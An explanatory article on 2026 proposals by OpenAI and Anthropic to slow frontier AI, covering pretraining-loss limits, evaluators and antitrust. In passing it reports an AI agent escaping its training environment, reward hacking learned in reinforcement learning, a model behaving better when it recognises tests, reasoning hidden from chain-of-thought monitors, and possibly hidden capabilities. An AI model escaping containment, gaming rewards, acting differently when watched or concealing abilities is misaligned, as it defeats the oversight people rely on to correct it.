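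In early September Pachocki argued that no developer should keep scaling up at maximum speed, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026). Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 11 September that OpenAI had already paused some development on its own and that Altman had told staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers.

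Altman and Brockman later said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But the pause followed an AI agent's escape from its training environment. A company whose systems have just failed may have to stop and repair them anyway, so the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI would give up a lead voluntarily.

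Amodei set out his three steps in mid-September:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but their endorsements did not commit OpenAI or xAI to any limit.

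Two months later OpenAI released data that developers almost always keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He linked to Amodei's essay when explaining the decision, so the disclosure was partly a response to it. Twelve days later Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, saying he was "responding in kind".

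It is less clear whether the two announcements of 30 November were connected. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the OpenAI essay appeared only hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. But that Monday was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, which may be why OpenAI chose it. Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits that loosen as safety methods improve, and prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

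So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to each other's disclosures with their own, but neither has described a pause as a response to the other's. Anthropic said it delayed training to improve its security and alignment, and OpenAI stopped after its own accident.

Sharing data could still make a later agreement easier to keep. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, restraint can collapse if a firm can hide its progress for too long. Anthropic's figures show that by August it had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, its strongest public model in early December. Competitors did not learn this for more than three months. If both companies keep publishing figures for internal models, each will learn sooner that the other has pulled ahead, and each can stop publishing if the other stops.

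### Pretraining loss and the proposal for common limits

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better.

Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of 0.5. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and 10% gives 2.30. The published figure is an average over text that the developer has kept out of training. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

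The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to less than 0.8 for the newest ones, according to *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) gives losses of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased November model. A loss of 0.732 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1, down from 2.7 for GPT-3.5.

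In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the way OpenAI measured its loss may have produced the change in rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text.

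Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, until people are better able to understand and monitor AI. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's forecast that "further transformative capabilities" will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though Pachocki does not know what they will be.

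If OpenAI's loss kept falling at the 2026 rate, it would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the company's November model and 0.68 about six weeks later. Developers who wanted their first limit in that range would have only a few months to negotiate it.

Loss has some advantages over ordinary tests for this purpose. It summarises broad ability in one number, and it remains informative when models get nearly every test question right. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it could give them early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

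### Why the two companies' figures are not comparable

Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. These numbers are far below OpenAI's, but they do not show that Anthropic's models predict text better.

One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same long word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2. If one company splits the word into two tokens and the other splits it into three, their average losses per token are 0.6 and 0.4. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than they are.

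*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. OpenAI's data was its own codebase.

None of this is hard to fix in principle. Developers could report loss per character instead of per token, and an independent body could test every model on the same text. In reply to Davidmanheim's objection, several OpenAI employees said that adjusting for tokens would be easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think a third party could assemble a shared set of text fairly easily. But developers would first have to choose that third party and give it access to unreleased models, and Pachocki did not name a candidate.

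### What happens if developers cap only pretraining

Kaplan's first objection is that a loss limit ignores reinforcement learning. His comparison uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
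| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Nearly all of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came after pretraining.

Kaplan also thinks a limit would be easy to get around. A developer could make its loss look worse by changing some technical details late in pretraining, with little effect on the finished product. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch crude tricks but warn that it may be unclear whether some changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, count as cheating.

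His third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. They could take a smaller model and do much more reinforcement learning on it. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning tasks. If one of them accidentally rewards cheating, intense training can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what its users want.

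To support this, Kaplan published results from automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four Claude models that had the same later training. Lower scores are better. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls the results preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the tests.

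The comparison also doesn't test his main claim. It shows that models with stronger pretraining scored better after the same later training, but his argument is about weaker models that get more later training. A better test would be to train a small model with reinforcement learning until it was as capable as a large one, then compare how the two behave.

OpenAI has the opposite worry, that better pretraining lets models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that there is evidence for this, including from a Claude model, but argues that the models that monitor them can improve too.

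Pachocki and Kaplan are closer in their positions than the public debate suggests. Pachocki wrote that limits should use loss "and other measurements", and named progress outside pretraining as a weakness of his own idea. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. He would add capability scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people remain.

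Kaplan's preference for capability scores does not obviously favour his employer, Anthropic. Its November internal model scored 186.3 on the index and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, so a common ceiling on it might stop Anthropic first. The comparison is rough because Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones, and had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model.

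Any cap on models also leaves developers free to keep discovering better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that these discoveries would accumulate unused, and that a company could get far ahead by breaking the agreement and using them. If they raised the payoff for cheating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma from 5 to 9, the weight that firms must give to the next round would rise from 0.5 to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 0.75. So a limit would become harder to keep the longer it lasted, unless it also restrained research. Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be worth having, partly because any delay gains time and partly because developers could improve the standard later.

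### What evaluators inside a company could confirm

When Anthropic announced its delay, some readers doubted that it was a real sacrifice. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on reinforcement learning as part of its normal cycle. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. A rival takes a risk by relying on a promise that depends on whistleblowers, particularly if employees fear dismissal.

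Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. In Amodei's plan, an outside group such as METR would work inside each company continuously, much as some bank supervisors do. Its staff would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. Anthropic says it has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has made the same commitment, according to 机器之心.

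To confirm the promises that developers have made or proposed so far, evaluators would need different kinds of evidence:

| Promise | Evidence an evaluator would need |
|---|---|
| The company has delayed pretraining | Records of what all its large computing clusters are doing |
| It waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Logs of who uses the model and for what |
| Its models have not crossed a loss limit | Its own measurement of each model on shared text, plus the training code and data |
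| It moved forward only once safeguards were ready | Test results, incident reports and frank conversations with staff |

The third row requires technical skill as well as access. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors might have to train a model further themselves to find out whether the company has hidden some of the model's abilities.

Evaluators would help rivals only if they could tell them whether a company is keeping its promise. A reliable yes or no would be enough. An evaluator working inside several developers could give each of them that answer about the others, but it would also have to keep each company's secrets from the rest.

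These arrangements are voluntary, so a company could still end an evaluator's access if the findings became inconvenient. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to accept evaluators, which would remove that option.

### How much time a six-week delay buys

Amodei calls Anthropic's delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible.

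Both could be right, because Amodei compares the delay with the distance between competitors, while Lifland estimates when AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic's researchers will keep improving their methods while the training run is delayed, and the run that starts in January can use those improvements to make up most of the lost time. On Lifland's estimate, each week of delay postpones the danger by half a day at most, although he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

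Lifland expects more from the waiting period that Amodei announced on the same day. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. This directly slows the cycle in which AI helps build better AI. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of the delay if the rule applied the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

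| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

The estimates for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. But the ranking makes sense even if the numbers are wrong, because a waiting period applies to each new frontier model, while the training delay happens only once.

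Investors do not seem to have thought the announcement would hurt Anthropic. Parekh (2026) says in *AI*, a newsletter post that cites Reuters, that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. Share prices can move for many reasons in a single morning, but these would probably have fallen if investors had believed Anthropic was giving up its lead. Either they expected the company to catch up quickly, as Lifland does, or they valued a reputation for caution more than six weeks of progress.

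### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Other US developers have contributed much less to the exchange. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement, and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House accord. But the published accounts of the November and December moves describe no comparable pause or disclosure by any of the three. On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Google and others to publish their loss figures, and people were still asking Google for its figures after Anthropic published its own.

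A company might stay quiet because its lawyers advise it to, or because it has slowed down without announcing it. Silence also gives Google a commercial advantage, since it can now study the progress of two close competitors without revealing its own. Intentionally or not, it is free-riding on their openness. If Google started training a much larger model during Anthropic's delay, outsiders would have no quick way of knowing.

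The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* says Altman took staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will soon learn how hard it is to get all the frontier developers to agree on one.

Chinese developers are a harder problem, because neither company's plan gives them a reason to slow down. Amodei says US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, six weeks without any US progress would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a year's pause would use up all of it.

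Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips while the US government seeks cooperation with China on safety. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them manage an accident but would not limit anyone's training. Lifland thinks even a successful domestic slowdown would be too short. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, so the United States should pause early to show China that it is serious and then try to negotiate an international agreement.

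### Why competition law stands in the way

A company may slow down by itself for almost any reason, but it takes on legal risk if it agrees with competitors to slow down. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to train models above a certain capability, their customers would get worse products than they would under competition. A court could see the agreement as a cartel limiting output.

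A good motive may not protect laboratories from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because competitors cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who argued that racing was unsafe would be making a similar claim.

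EU law is even more explicit, since it names agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Unlike that agreement, which made cars dirtier, a pacing agreement would aim to make AI safer. The EU allows some restrictive agreements if consumers get a fair share of the benefits and the companies still compete. But developers who capped the capability of all leading models would have trouble showing that enough competition remained.

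In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield examined proposals for cooperation between AI developers and warned that some could conflict with competition law. Alaga and Schuett proposed a more specific scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, which would pause related work until adequate precautions were in place. The developers could do this under public pressure alone, under a contract, through a shared auditor, or because a law required it. Alaga and Schuett considered the scheme promising but named antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

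The choice between those versions matters legally. A contract to pause is plainly an agreement between competitors. If each company announces its own limit and the others follow, there may be no agreement, since businesses are free to react to what rivals do publicly. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea roughly this way, with developers individually adopting common limits. But courts can infer an agreement from matching behaviour if they also find private discussions about it, so executives would have to be careful about what they said to each other.

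Punishing a company that stays outside could be riskier still. If the signatories and their suppliers agreed to deny an abstainer computing power until it accepted the limit, that would be a group boycott, which US courts have long treated with suspicion. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, even though the designers said they were only fighting piracy. Courts are most likely to condemn a boycott when the participants control something the target needs to compete. A refusal strong enough to make an AI developer comply is therefore also the most likely to be illegal. KAIST's critics and ChatGPT's former users faced much less antitrust risk because they were not competitors trying to control a market.

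Developers can cooperate in many ways without limiting output. They can generally publish safety research, share information about security threats, and develop common testing methods through an open process. United States law also protects joint lobbying for legislation, including statements like the one in July. Exchanging unpublished plans for future models would be much riskier, since competitors could use them to coordinate on products and prices. OpenAI and Anthropic reduced that risk by publishing their loss curves.

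Companies that want to go further can ask the US Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. A favorable answer would not stop a state or a customer from suing, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Informal encouragement from officials gives even less protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had tacitly approved it, so the White House's support for its accord would not by itself protect a later pact on training limits.

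Congress could fully protect companies from antitrust claims by passing a law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is one model. It gives companies a defence against such claims when they join voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. A similar exemption for AI could apply only to limits approved by a public body, and could expire after a fixed period. Without such conditions, leading developers could use the exemption to keep out new competitors or raise prices.

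### Whether only a law can hold an agreement together

If developers need Congress to let them agree on a limit, Congress could also impose the limit itself. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, and a statute can bind a company that would never have signed a voluntary agreement. It can also set a penalty large enough to deter violations. OpenAI argues in its essay that shared rules are necessary because careful developers would otherwise fall behind, but that problem remains if even one capable company refuses to join a voluntary rule.

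Amodei largely agrees. His November essay asks for a federal law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and that limits how fast AI can improve itself. It would also let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. Amodei also thinks lawsuits over harm are necessary but not enough. Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that the threat of damages alone does not give companies the right incentives.

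Supporters of voluntary action reply that legislators cannot write a good limit until somebody has worked out how to measure AI progress. When he signed the July statement, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Amodei likewise describes Anthropic's measures as first steps he hopes to formalise.

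The disclosures of late 2026 support that reply. Less than two weeks after Pachocki proposed loss as a common measure, critics and competitors had exposed several serious flaws in it. If Congress had put a simple loss limit into law in November, correcting the law could have taken years.

Anthropic also revealed a weakness in existing laws. California's law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵. Kaplan expects a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run, because better methods now matter more than the size of the run.

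Voluntary measures could also become an excuse to delay legislation, since companies can point to their evaluators and waiting periods as proof that the industry is acting. This is less of a concern with Anthropic because Amodei has asked for a law, but other developers could still use its example to argue for delay. Political conditions may also change soon. The Trump administration has promised not to limit AI development, but the balance of power in Washington is about to shift after the November elections, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions.

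For now, the companies decide for themselves when to start again. Amodei says Anthropic will postpone its training run beyond January if necessary. Its evaluators may be able to judge whether its security and alignment are good enough by then, but they have no legal power to stop the run.
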